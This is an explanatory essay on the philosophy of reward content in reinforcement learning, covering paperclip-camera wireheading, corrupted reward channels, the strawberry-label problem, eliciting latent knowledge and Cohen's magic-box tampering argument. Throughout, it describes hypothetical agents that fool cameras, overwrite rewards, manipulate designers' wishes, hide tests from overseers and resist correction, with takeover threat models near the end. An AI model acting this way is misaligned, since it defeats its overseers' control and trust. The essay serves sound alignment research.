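# What a learned reward is about: making paperclips or obtaining images of them

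## What does it mean to ask what a reward is about?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to receive more reward. The people who set up the training intend the number to stand for something they want, such as a won game of chess or a clean floor. But several things have to happen before the number reaches the program, and the reward could be about any of them. Philosophers were asking this sort of question about frogs and people long before it came up for machines.

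The philosopher Steve Petersen (2020) gave a simple machine version in *Machines learning values*. Suppose a learner receives reward whenever its camera feed shows huge piles of paperclips. A clever learner could tape a sharp photograph of such piles over the lens and collect reward from then on without making any paperclips. A learner that understood its own construction could skip the tape and inject the digitised picture somewhere behind the camera.

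A machine that obtains images of paperclips instead of making paperclips may have failed to carry out an order to make them, or it may have carried out an order to obtain the images. To decide which, Petersen suggests laying out the typical sequence of causes behind the machine's behaviour and asking which is the content-determining cause, the one that fixes what the reward is about. He offers three candidates: the designers' intentions, a distal cause far from the learner; the paperclips, an intermediate cause; and the stream of digitised images, a proximal cause close to the learner. He thinks the content of a single reward like this one is unclear, and he proposes combining several kinds of reward so that together they point to the paperclips.

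Petersen has a practical reason for asking. He wants to know how people could teach machines far more intelligent than themselves human values that are too complex to write down as a program. Teaching by reward works only if the machine learns the value its teachers have in mind. He repeats AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that a machine treating the appearance of smiles as a stand-in for happiness might cover everything within reach with microscopic smiley faces.

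### How the reward reaches the learner

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* describes an agent and an environment that exchange signals. The agent is a program that sends actions to the environment, which is whatever the agent interacts with. The environment returns observations, which give the agent information about its surroundings, and a reward signal, which is a number. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

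The reward signal comes from a reward function, a rule that computes the number from whatever information reaches it. As Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this is typically an ordinary program running on a nearby computer. In the paperclip case, the reward function works from the camera's pictures, and nothing in the process counts the paperclips themselves. In one round, the machine might bend a length of wire and drop it on a pile, which the camera then photographs. The reward function receives the picture as a grid of pixel values, finds forty shapes that match its pattern for a paperclip, and outputs 40. The learning process then adjusts the policy so that bending wire becomes more likely in similar circumstances.

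### Content, and two ways of being unsure about it

Philosophers use the word "content" for what a signal or inner state is about, and so for what would make it true or satisfied. On a wall thermostat, for example, the thermometer reading is a report that the room is at 17 degrees, which may be false if the sensor sits in a draught. The dial setting is a directive to bring the room to 20 degrees. If the room is cold, the directive is unfulfilled rather than false.

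Petersen distinguishes indicative content from imperative content. In humans, the standard examples are beliefs and desires, respectively, but he warns that the boundary is not sharp. For example, "Gather the purple berries" directs the body's movements, but it is also a hypothesis about how to get fed. A reward can also be read either way, as a report that the last action went well or as a directive to bring about more of the same. Petersen's question about the paperclip machine treats the reward as a directive.

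Petersen uses functionalism to answer the objection that a machine has no content at all. Functionalism is the view that having a mental state means having the right combination of inputs, internal processing and outputs. On this view, a system does value paperclips in the relevant sense if it processes what it senses in the right way to produce behaviour aimed at more paperclips. Petersen follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that an ordinary factory press is not resourceful enough to qualify, since it makes no paperclips if the wire goes in crooked. A machine that fetched its own wire, protected its power supply and coaxed people into bringing more metal would be a better candidate. Petersen adds that a superintelligent machine that behaved as if it valued paperclips above everything would be just as dangerous even if philosophers declared that it had no genuine values.

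We can be unsure what a state is about in two ways. The first is underdetermination, where the state has a particular content but the evidence does not show which. If a stranger waves from across the street, you may be unable to tell whether she is greeting you or the man behind you, but she knows, and you could find out by asking her. The second is indeterminacy, where there is no fact about which content the state has, so more evidence would not help. It is like asking on which day a child became tall, when there is no such day.

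Petersen has grown sympathetic to Dennett's doubt that simple creatures have determinate mental content in the disputed cases. He also proposes that richer connections with the environment make content determinate, though he adds in a footnote that perhaps they only determine what observers can know and attribute. This distinction matters to the designers of the paperclip machine. Better tests or a look inside the machine might reveal what the reward is about if its content is definite but underdetermined by the evidence so far. If the content is indeterminate, there is no definite content to find, and the designers would have to alter the machine to give it one.

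### The reward chain and four readings

The reward chain in the running example has four links: the paperclips, the scene before the camera, the digitised image and the reward number. Write *s* for the scene, *x* for the image and *r* for the number. Then

*x* = *C*(*s*) and *r* = *R*(*x*),

where *C* is what the camera does with the light that enters it and *R* is the reward function. The quantity of paperclips in the workshop appears in neither equation. It affects *r* only because, in ordinary conditions, more paperclips in the workshop put more paperclips in the scene.

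Petersen's two tricks break the chain in different places. A photograph placed in front of the camera breaks the link between the paperclips and the scene, but the camera still records the scene accurately. An injected image bypasses the camera. Everitt and colleagues also note that a camera pointed at a picture still works correctly, so they define tampering by how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task rather than to the full state of the world.

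On the purpose reading, the reward means "do what the designers built this for". On the paperclip reading, it means "make paperclips", and on the image reading, "obtain images of paperclips", whatever produces the images. These are Petersen's distal, intermediate and proximal candidates, respectively. (The labels are relative. Philosophers of perception usually call the object itself, here the paperclips, the distal cause.) A fourth reading, the number reading, is "make the reward number high", which is one step closer to the learner in the causal chain than Petersen's proximal candidate. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes how an agent could arrive at this reading. People send a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and they leave the agent to work out what. The agent may conclude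 that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this.

The reward could also be about the scene in front of the camera, in which case the goal is to put something there that looks like paperclips. A photograph of paperclips would meet that goal, but an injected image would not. There are as many possible readings as there are links in the causal chain, and the chain can be divided as finely as one likes.

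### Why the wiring exists and why it fired

Petersen lists the designers' intentions as one more cause on the chain, but they belong there in a different way from the paperclips. The difference is the one the philosopher Fred Dretske draws between triggering and structuring causes in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004). A triggering cause is an event or condition that comes before an effect and that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause causes a triggering cause to have the effect it has. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are structuring causes because they explain why moving the mouse has that result.

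Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives a second example, a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature triggers the heating, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. To explain that, one has to go back to how someone wired the thermostat.

The same distinction applies to the paperclip machine. A reward of 40 arrives at noon because there are forty paperclips on the pile. Paperclips rather than teaspoons bring reward in this machine because its designers wanted paperclips and built it that way. Strictly speaking, the structuring cause is what the designers did, and their purpose explains why they did it.

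The two causes explain different things, so measuring distance along the causal chain can't settle the choice between the purpose reading and the paperclip reading. Taping up the photograph changes the trigger from metal to ink on paper, but it doesn't change the structuring cause, because the designers still built the machine to get paperclips. Someone who holds that purpose fixes content can therefore say that the reward is now given in error, while someone who looks only at present triggers will find it harder to identify an error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske himself turned to function when he tried to separate the causes that fix content from those that merely produce the signal.

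A person's approval can also be one of the events that trigger a reward, as when a supervisor watches the machine and types in each reward by hand. If engineers instead train a reward function on her past judgements, which Everitt and colleagues describe as common practice, those judgements helped to structure the program that now issues the reward. So whether "what the designers want" counts as a trigger or as part of the structure depends on how the engineers arranged the training. It also depends on which effect one wants to explain. Ludwig points out that the structuring cause of the thermostat's behaviour was itself the triggering cause of the wiring.

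### Four things that may have content

Petersen's question is about the reward signal. Other things in the same workshop may also have content, and it is easy to switch from one to another without noticing.

The designers' wish is an instruction in their heads. It may be vague, since they may never have considered whether bent or rusty paperclips count. The reward function is a written rule. Taken literally, the rule in the example is about arrays of pixels, although its programmer may have named it "count paperclips" and a colleague who reads the code will take it to be about paperclips. The reward signal is a single number at one moment, such as 40. The trained agent's own goal, if it has one, is whatever inside the finished system steers its choices.

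Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward function, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the implemented reward function, which is the program that actually runs. They call what the agent receives the observed reward. They mention work that divides the safety problem into outer alignment, which concerns the training process, and inner alignment, which concerns the model that training produces. They address only outer alignment, so they do not analyze the agent's own goal.

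Some definitions stipulate that an agent's goal is to maximise its reward signal. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* defines the goal this way, so in a sense the goal is fixed. Under this definition, the number reading is true of every agent's goal before anyone has examined a machine. The convention is sensible for a general measure of intelligence, but it is not evidence about what a particular trained program pursues.

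With the photograph in place, the designers do not get the paperclips they wanted, although the reward function has run without error and the signal is high. If the agent knows it is looking at a photograph and tapes it up anyway, that is some evidence that its goal was not paperclips, but it is not new evidence about what the designers wanted.

### What turns on the choice

The table treats the reward as a directive and gives, for each reading, whether the machine has fulfilled it.

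| What the machine does | Purpose reading | Paperclip reading | Image reading | Number reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes paperclips in front of the camera | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| Tapes a photograph of paperclips over the lens | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| Injects a stored image behind the camera | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
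| Makes paperclips out of the camera's sight | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled |
| Goes on making them in view when the designers now want fewer | Unfulfilled, if the purpose follows their present wishes | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled, until the designers change the reward function |
| Overwrites the reward number and ignores the image | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled | Fulfilled |

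Only the last row fully separates the image reading from the number reading. Everitt and colleagues treat the two kinds of interference as separate problems. An agent may feed the reward function false information, like a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Or it may alter the reward function or its output. They compare this second kind to a 1950s experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre, and pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep. Petersen calls all such behaviour wireheading, a word that comes from experiments of this kind.

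The row about paperclips out of sight matters to an employer even though it involves no trickery. A machine that pursues images of paperclips has no reason to fill an order in an unlit warehouse, even if it works well on the bench.

In the first row the verdict is the same under every reading, and many machines only ever face the situation that row describes. One example is a machine that engineers have bolted to a bench, with its camera and computer out of its reach. It can get a high number only by getting paperclips into the image, and it can do that only by getting them onto the bench. It will therefore bend wire whichever of the four directives it follows, and its owners could watch it for years and be content with any of them.

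Everitt and colleagues describe a toy world in which the different readings of a reward favor different behavior. An agent moves around a grid, where it can push a diamond and a rock. It sees four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its most recent observation of a goal area. Each visit to a special square elsewhere on the grid adds a fake diamond to one of the four squares in the agent's view, where it stays as the agent moves, like a picture taped to part of a lens. Without the special square, the agent can earn reward only by pushing the real diamond to the goal. With it, the agent earns the most by collecting fakes until they fill its view and then walking to the goal area. The reward function is the same in both versions, and only the actions available to the agent differ, which is why Everitt and colleagues expected such problems to become more common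 as agents grew more capable.

However, being able to fool its camera with a photograph does not by itself give a machine a reason to do so. A machine that covers its only camera can no longer see, which is a disadvantage if it needs to see to keep earning reward. Everitt and colleagues note that this deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations. A paperclip machine with one camera for steering and another for its reward could cover the reward camera and still see to steer.

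The image and number readings describe a failure that could do more than waste the owners' money. A machine that sits in front of a photograph to keep its number high, tomorrow as well as today, has a reason to stop anyone from taking the photograph down. An article in The Decoder that presents the argument of Cohen and colleagues to general readers warns that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's continued survival.

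### When the reward really is about paperclips

The best-known example of a machine that pursues paperclips is a reason for caution for designers who would prefer that goal to the pursuit of photographs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the machine twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first uses it to argue that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later describes it as an accident, in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system and the machine turns first the earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, though nobody in either passage asks for paperclips.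 *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the general claim behind the example, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

Bostrom's machine has a goal about actual paperclips rather than photographs of them, so it makes actual paperclips. Its programmers never wanted this. Even the owners of a paperclip factory want only so many, at a reasonable price, and they want the planet to still have people and offices. A reward can therefore be about the object, and about nothing nearer to the learner, and still miss the designers' objective. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own results, since a design that removes the incentive to tamper still leaves open how to specify a good reward function.

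### Is it safe to aim at what the designers want?

The purpose reading seems to deal with both the photograph and the factories in space. Bostrom proposed something close to it in 2003. He wrote that people could ask a superintelligence to help them work out what they really intended by a request, which would reduce the risk from clumsy wording. This does not remove another danger he listed, that the machine might serve its creators faithfully but everyone else badly.

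The word "purpose" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to what the designers wanted when they built the machine or to what they want now. Structuring causes lie in the past, which suggests the first reading. If the original purpose fixes the content, and that purpose was a large supply of paperclips, then the reward's meaning stays the same when the designers change their minds, and the machine will go on filling the warehouse. If present wishes fix the content, the machine will slow down when the designers want fewer paperclips, as most people would hope. But it then has two ways to fulfil the directive. If it makes 5,000 paperclips a day and the designers now want 500, it can either cut production or get the designers to want 5,000.

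Petersen calls the corresponding move within a single mind "thinkful wishing". In this reversal of wishful thinking, people adjust their desires to fit their beliefs, like the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he never wanted them. The paperclip machine would be adjusting somebody else's desires in this way. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would probably have the means, since he counted fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies it would be likely to develop. Everitt and colleagues mention the unproven hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence their users' emotional state to generate more likes. Even an agent that pursues a fixed intention, and cannot gain by altering it, may behave badly while finding out what that intention is. Their example is an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about her preferences.

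*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the problem of changing wishes. The usual model of a decision-making agent, a Markov decision process, has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a function *T* that gives the probability of each next state, and one fixed reward function *R*. The paper adds a set Θ of possible versions of a person's reward function, so the reward becomes *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for such things as the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. θ can change over time, and the AI's actions can influence how it changes. In the paperclip case, the designers might at first want 500 a day and later, after some persuasion, 5,000. The persuasion was a complete success by their later θ, but by the earlier one the AI failed to do as they wished.

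Which θ should count? The paper compares eight natural notions of alignment and finds that each may fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. It also argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence when people's preferences can change. If the machine were held to the earliest θ, it would gain nothing by manipulating the designers, but this would also keep it from responding to an honest change of mind, such as the designers discovering that they have enough paperclips.

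## Why does the training record not settle which cause is meant?

Designers who know which reading they want still have to train a machine that adopts it, and the training record does little to help. The record lists what the machine observed, what it did and what reward it received. In ordinary conditions, all the links in the reward chain change together, so the record fits every reading equally well. If something interferes between two links, the reward changes with the link nearer to the learner, which is evidence against the reading that the reward is about paperclips.

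### When nothing interferes

Suppose there are 12 paperclips on the bench on Monday, 25 on Tuesday and 40 on Wednesday. If the camera and the program work normally, the scene before the camera and the image contain the same number of paperclips as the bench each day, and the reward equals that number. In a table with one column for each link, all the columns would be the same, and a learner could predict the reward perfectly from any of them. The columns would still match after another thousand days like these.

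The learner can tell the readings apart only from a row in which the columns differ. If a photograph covers the lens one day, the table might have 0 paperclips on the bench and 40 in the image. The reward function works from the image, so the reward that day is 40. Unless somebody corrects the reward, every row that separates paperclips from images of paperclips will support the reading that the reward is about images.

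A column for the designers' purpose would not be useful, because they wanted paperclips on all three days and a factor that never varies cannot be correlated with anything. The record is therefore evidence neither for nor against the purpose reading.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general version of this point. They distinguish the observed reward from the true reward, which reflects what the designers want. For each state of the world *w*, let *t*(*w*) be the true reward, a number from 0 to 1, and let *c<sub>w</sub>* be a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed one. The agent then observes

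*o*(*w*) = *c<sub>w</sub>*(*t*(*w*)).

A second possible world has the opposite true reward, 1 − *t*(*w*), and a corruption function that subtracts its input from 1 before applying *c<sub>w</sub>*. The two reversals cancel out, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. In one world, paperclips on the bench are worth 1 and a photograph is worth 0, while in the other these values are swapped. The agent observes 1 for both the paperclips and the photograph in either world. A policy that earns 90 units of true reward over 100 rounds in one world will earn 10 in the other, and the agent cannot tell from its observations which world it is in.

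The theorem is about regret, or how far a policy's true reward falls short of that of the best policy for that world. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues say this is not surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. In practice, people have good reasons to believe that cameras usually work and that employers who buy wire do not secretly want photographs. But these reasons come from outside the record, and a machine that starts without them cannot get them from its rewards.

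### The strawberry and the button

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a case that uses labels instead of rewards. Some people want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam, and they teach it what they mean with labeled examples. User1 places various objects on the pedestal. User2 watches and presses a button when she sees something there that looks like a strawberry, which labels the object as a positive example. After training, the AI can make its own objects.

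A label is the last step in a long sequence. A farm grows a strawberry, User1 puts it on the pedestal, and User2 sees it, classifies it as a strawberry and presses the button. The people want the AI to learn about the fruit on the pedestal, but other concepts also separate the positive examples from the negative ones. The AI could learn "things that come from strawberry farms", "things that make User2 think of a strawberry" or "anything that ends with a press of the button". An AI that learned the second concept might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool User2. One that learned the third might build a small robot to press the button.

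The webcam makes another mistake possible. Arbital's companion page, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, points out that the AI sees only a pattern of pixels. The AI could therefore learn that the pixels themselves are a strawberry and put a picture in front of the webcam, as in Petersen's case.

So far the concepts fit the labels equally well. Yudkowsky then adds a case that separates them, in which User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button while there is a scarf on the pedestal. No fact about strawberries or farms explains this label, and User2's beliefs don't either, because she never took the scarf for a strawberry. To predict it, a learner would have to take into account that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor. Similarly, if a few convincing fakes get into the training set, a learner will predict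 the labels best if it knows what makes a person believe that something is a strawberry.

These accidents all favour concepts nearer to the label. A strawberry can affect the label only through what User2 sees and does, so a concept about her button presses already accounts for strawberries as far as they matter. But a concept about strawberries leaves out anything that happens later, such as the fall. In information theory, if *A* affects *Y* only through *B*, then *B* carries at least as much information about *Y* as *A* does. Here *A* is the fruit, *B* is the press and *Y* is the label. The fruit and the press are equally informative about the label when nothing goes wrong between them, and whenever they differ, the press is more informative.

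This argument applies only to a learner that understands the later links. An AI that knows about fruit but not about people cannot form a concept of what fools User2. Yudkowsky thinks this makes the problem worse, since an AI might learn "strawberry" during development, pass every test, and come to understand User2's psychology only later. It would then be able to form the concept that fits the labels better for the first time, when it is already more capable.

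### What the mistakes cost

If fit were all that mattered, "button pressed" would always win or tie. But a learner may also prefer simple concepts, and a concept that includes a person's psychology or the state of a control room floor is not simple. The minimum description length principle puts both considerations on one scale by measuring them in bits. Under the two-part code that *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes, a sender first transmits a model and then transmits the labels with that model's help. The best model is the one that makes the total shortest:

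total length = bits for the concept + bits for the labels, given the concept.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and User2 pressed the button for eight plastic strawberries that fooled her and for two other objects because her finger slipped. "Strawberry" then fails to match ten labels, "looks like a strawberry to the user" fails to match only the two from the slips, and "button pressed" matches all 1,000.

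An event with probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to encode, so rare events are expensive. A learner that uses "strawberry" and expects it to be wrong 1% of the time pays about 6.64 bits for each of the ten errors and 0.0145 bits for each of the 990 correct labels. This comes to about 81 bits. With "looks like a strawberry to the user" and an expected error rate of 0.2%, the same calculation gives about 21 bits. "Button pressed" costs 0. (Another method is to count the ways of choosing which labels are wrong, with the formula for choosing *d* items out of *m* that appears in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*. It gives 78 and 19 bits, so the gap is almost the same.)

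The learner therefore saves 60 bits on the labels by replacing "strawberry" with "looks like a strawberry to the user". It will keep "strawberry" only if modelling the user takes over 60 bits more than describing the fruit. It will prefer "strawberry" to "button pressed" only if describing the button takes over 81 bits more than describing the fruit.

Sixty bits is less than eight characters in an ordinary text file. A learner that had to describe human vision from scratch would need far more, so it would keep "strawberry" and treat the ten odd labels as noise. But a learner that already has a detailed model of people, because it needs one for other tasks, only has to point to the relevant part of that model. Picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits. If "strawberry" and "what User2 takes for a strawberry" are both among the million, each takes about 20 bits to specify, and the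 eight plastic strawberries determine which one the learner picks.

The 0 for "button pressed" also assumes that the learner can observe the button, or at least work out what happened in the control room. If it sees only the pedestal, it cannot predict the slips, and "button pressed" will need 21 bits for the labels too.

### More labels and cleaner labels

Describing a concept takes a fixed number of bits, but correcting its errors takes more bits as the number of labels grows. The table gives the bits needed for the labels in four training sets.

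| Concept | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels with the same error rates | 1,000 labels with the two slips but no plastic strawberries | 1,000 labels without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 81 | 808 | 21 | 0 |
| Looks like a strawberry to the user | 21 | 208 | 21 | 0 |
| Button pressed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If mistakes continue at the same rate, every thousand labels add 60 bits to the advantage of "looks like a strawberry to the user" over "strawberry". If modelling the user takes an extra 6,000 bits, "strawberry" will have the shorter total description until there are about 100,000 labels, and the longer one from then on. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* states the general rule that, as the data grow, the code behaves more and more like the hypothesis that compresses them most. Collecting more labels is the usual remedy for a learner that has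 picked up the wrong concept, but here it makes the problem worse.

Cleaner labels help, but it matters which mistakes the teachers remove. Without the plastic strawberries, "strawberry" and "looks like a strawberry to the user" fit equally well, and the simpler one wins, however small the margin. The slips then favour only "button pressed". But the plastic strawberries are the harder mistakes to remove. User2 would notice that she had fallen over, but she labelled the plastic strawberries as positive because she could not tell that they were plastic.

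If the labels contain no mistakes, they do not favour one concept over another, however many labels there are. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, make the same point with a different example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, using a model that predicts what a camera there will show. A second component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and people train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. The reporter could be a direct translator, which translates what the prediction model has inferred into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If the people who label the cases ever make a mistake, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. If they never do, both reporters give identical answers in training, and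 Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would find.

Whether simplicity favours the honest concept in such a tie depends on how the learner represents the world. In one of Christiano and colleagues' illustrations, a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the prediction model represents what is at each point in space. The direct translator needs a rule that connects the two, and that rule adds to its description length. A learner that represents the world in this way would also need bits to specify "strawberry".

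Experiments also fail to identify the strawberry as the intended cause. To test whether the labels depend on User2's opinion or only on the button, the AI can press the button when she sees no strawberry. The label comes back positive, which supports "button pressed". Adding a User3 with an override button to cancel false positives only makes the causal sequence longer, since the AI can fool or bypass User3 too. Yudkowsky proposes some ways around the problem, such as having the AI ask people in words which concept they meant, but he warns that a sufficiently advanced AI's experiments can interfere with the channel meant to inform it.

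### The magic box

Cohen and colleagues start from a thought experiment in which labelling is not a problem. Michael Cohen explained it in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. People point a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and an agent receives it as a reward. The agent starts with no model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

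Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has observed so far. The box hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the box displays, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, terms he says he took from the philosophical problem of distal content. They make the same predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. An agent that believes the box hypothesis will try to improve the world, since by assumption nothing else raises the number on the box. An agent that believes the camera hypothesis will see that it can raise its reward more easily by putting a high number in front of the camera.

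To find out which is true, the agent can write a different number on a sheet of paper and hold it between the box and the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent writes 1. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, but the reward is 1, as the camera hypothesis predicts.

Even an agent that began with a strong preference for the box hypothesis would have to change its mind. Say it gave the camera hypothesis a probability of 1% and the box hypothesis 99%. If the box hypothesis is true, a reward of 1 needs some fluke, such as the box jumping to 1 at that moment, and the agent might give this a probability of 0.001. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the camera hypothesis after the test is

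(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

One test with a sheet of paper has raised the agent's probability from 1% to 91%, and a second test with the same result would raise it to about 99.99%. An agent that started at one in a million would be at about 0.1% after one such test, 50% after two and 99.9% after three.

An interviewer at Hear This Idea suggested that the people in charge could try to prevent this by holding up the paper themselves during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen replied that they would need some way to tell the agent, such as a button that marks a reward as invalid, and that the camera hypothesis could then become "the reward is what the camera sees, as long as nobody has pressed the button". This version is a little more complicated, but it still fits the whole training record. Cohen thought that enough measures of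 this kind might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that an agent would never consider it, and that people should investigate whether this approach is reasonable.

### Would an agent run the test?

Cohen's argument rests on six assumptions. Four determine whether an advanced agent would come to believe the camera hypothesis: it forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do; it plans rationally under uncertainty, including judging when information is worth the effort of getting it; it does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis; and experiments that would separate the hypotheses take little effort. The other two concern what the agent could do once it believed the camera hypothesis: with a rich enough set of possible actions, it is probably possible to take over the world, and an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at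 any winnable game.

Cohen defends the assumption about forming hypotheses with the example of an agent that must play a series of new video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must spend the first few rounds of each game guessing what earns reward and testing its guesses. The example is convincing for agents that must work out new tasks as they go, but less so for a program trained on a single narrow task, which Cohen concedes might do well without such reasoning. Some researchers also object that trained agents need not aim at reward at all.

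The assumption about bias sometimes fails, as in Cohen's own example of a chess program. "I get reward when I win at chess" is much simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on some planet is simulating a chess game and reward arrives when that computer records a win. A rational chess program would give the complicated hypothesis so little weight that it would never investigate. Investigating would also be hard, since the program can only move chess pieces. But an agent that works with computers and cameras every day needs to represent them anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. A model of the user added little complexity in the strawberry case for the same reason.

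Bits make it possible to compare the two cases. A common way to turn simplicity into a prior is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description. A result that is 1,000 times more likely on one hypothesis than on the other provides about 10 bits of evidence. If the camera hypothesis took 60 bits more to describe than the box hypothesis, six such results from tests with the sheet of paper would make the two about equally probable. A few tests would therefore be enough to outweigh the prior, but the prior could keep the agent from ever running them.

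Whether a rational agent would collect the evidence depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the box usually displays 0.6, and the agent gives up one round's reward to test a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. If the camera hypothesis is true, the paper would add 0.4 to the reward in every later round. With a prior of 1%, the expected gain is 0.004 per round, so the test is worthwhile if the agent cares about more than 150 rounds. With a prior of one in a billion, it would have to care about more than 1.5 billion rounds. Cohen similarly argues that an agent should not bother to test two hypotheses if it considers one a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards.

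The assumption that tests sacrifice little reward looks weaker if people can see them. If people see the machine hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera, they may switch it off for good, and it would lose 0.6 in every later round. This loss grows with the number of rounds just as the gain does, so planning further ahead does not make the test more attractive. With a 1% prior, if the chance of being switched off is more than about 0.7%, the test lowers expected reward however far ahead the machine plans. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find experiments that sacrifice little reward, and it might, for example, wait until everyone has gone home. But his argument then needs an agent that is good at hiding its actions as well as at reasoning about reward.

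The agent may not need to run an experiment, though. A fly could land on the lens and turn a 3 into an 8, or a visitor could walk past in a shirt with a number on it. An attentive agent could learn as much from these accidents as from its own test with a sheet of paper. User2's fall was one such accidental test. A camera will have many of them over a long working life, so keeping an agent from experimenting may only delay the result.

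Cohen does not claim that rational testing is inevitable. He told Hear This Idea that he had deliberately designed an agent for which the assumption about rational planning fails, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do plan this way. The argument therefore applies only to agents that plan rationally, and a designer can try to avoid its conclusion by building another kind.

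### Meaning and cause

Suppose all the assumptions hold, and the agent runs the test and is now 91% sure of the camera hypothesis. It has learned that the reward depends on what the camera sees. The designers already knew this, since they installed the camera. They would have confidently predicted a reward of 1, and they would still say that the reward was supposed to be about the number on the box.

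The test cannot contradict them because, under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. "The reward is caused by what the camera sees" and "the reward is caused by what the box displays" predict different results, but "the designers meant the number on the box" and "the designers meant the number in the camera" predict the same result, because the wiring is the same. The 91% applies to a hypothesis about causes, and the test does not change the probability of any hypothesis about what the designers meant.

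The test would also prove too much. An agent that injects a number into the wire behind the camera would refute the camera hypothesis, and one that overwrites the memory cell where the reward ends up would refute the wire hypothesis. Each test favors the cause closer to the stored reward. If such tests settled what the reward is about, the number reading would be right for every machine, whatever its designers wanted and whatever it had learned to do.

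None of this makes the agent any safer. If it chooses its actions by predicted reward, it needs only the causal hypothesis, and it will hold up the paper whatever the reward means. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the two hypotheses are equally correct as long as the agent never interrupts the channel. This is true of their predictions, but whether they are equally correct about what the reward means is a separate question, which arises even for a machine that never touches the channel.

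People make this distinction easily with ordinary instruments. The needle of a car's fuel gauge moves with a float in the tank. If a mechanic lifts the float by hand in an empty tank, the needle goes to "full", which proves that it follows the float and not the fuel. She concludes that a gauge can be wrong, not that this one was about the float all along. But to call it wrong, she must already take it to be about fuel, and she did not learn that from the experiment.

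## How do theories of representation choose among the causes of a signal?

The mechanic could call the fuel gauge wrong because she already took it to be about fuel, and its designers would have agreed with her. Philosophers who ask what makes a signal about one of its causes rather than another have argued over the frog for decades, because its eye has no designer who could settle the question.

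A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported in 1959, in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, that some fibres in the frog's optic nerve respond best to such things. At a pond these are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at a tossed metal pellet. Just before it snaps, a particular state arises in its brain. This state could be about food, a fly, a small dark moving thing or a spot on the retina. When the frog snaps at a pellet and swallows it, the state is false if it is about food or flies, but true if it is about small dark moving things or retinal spots.

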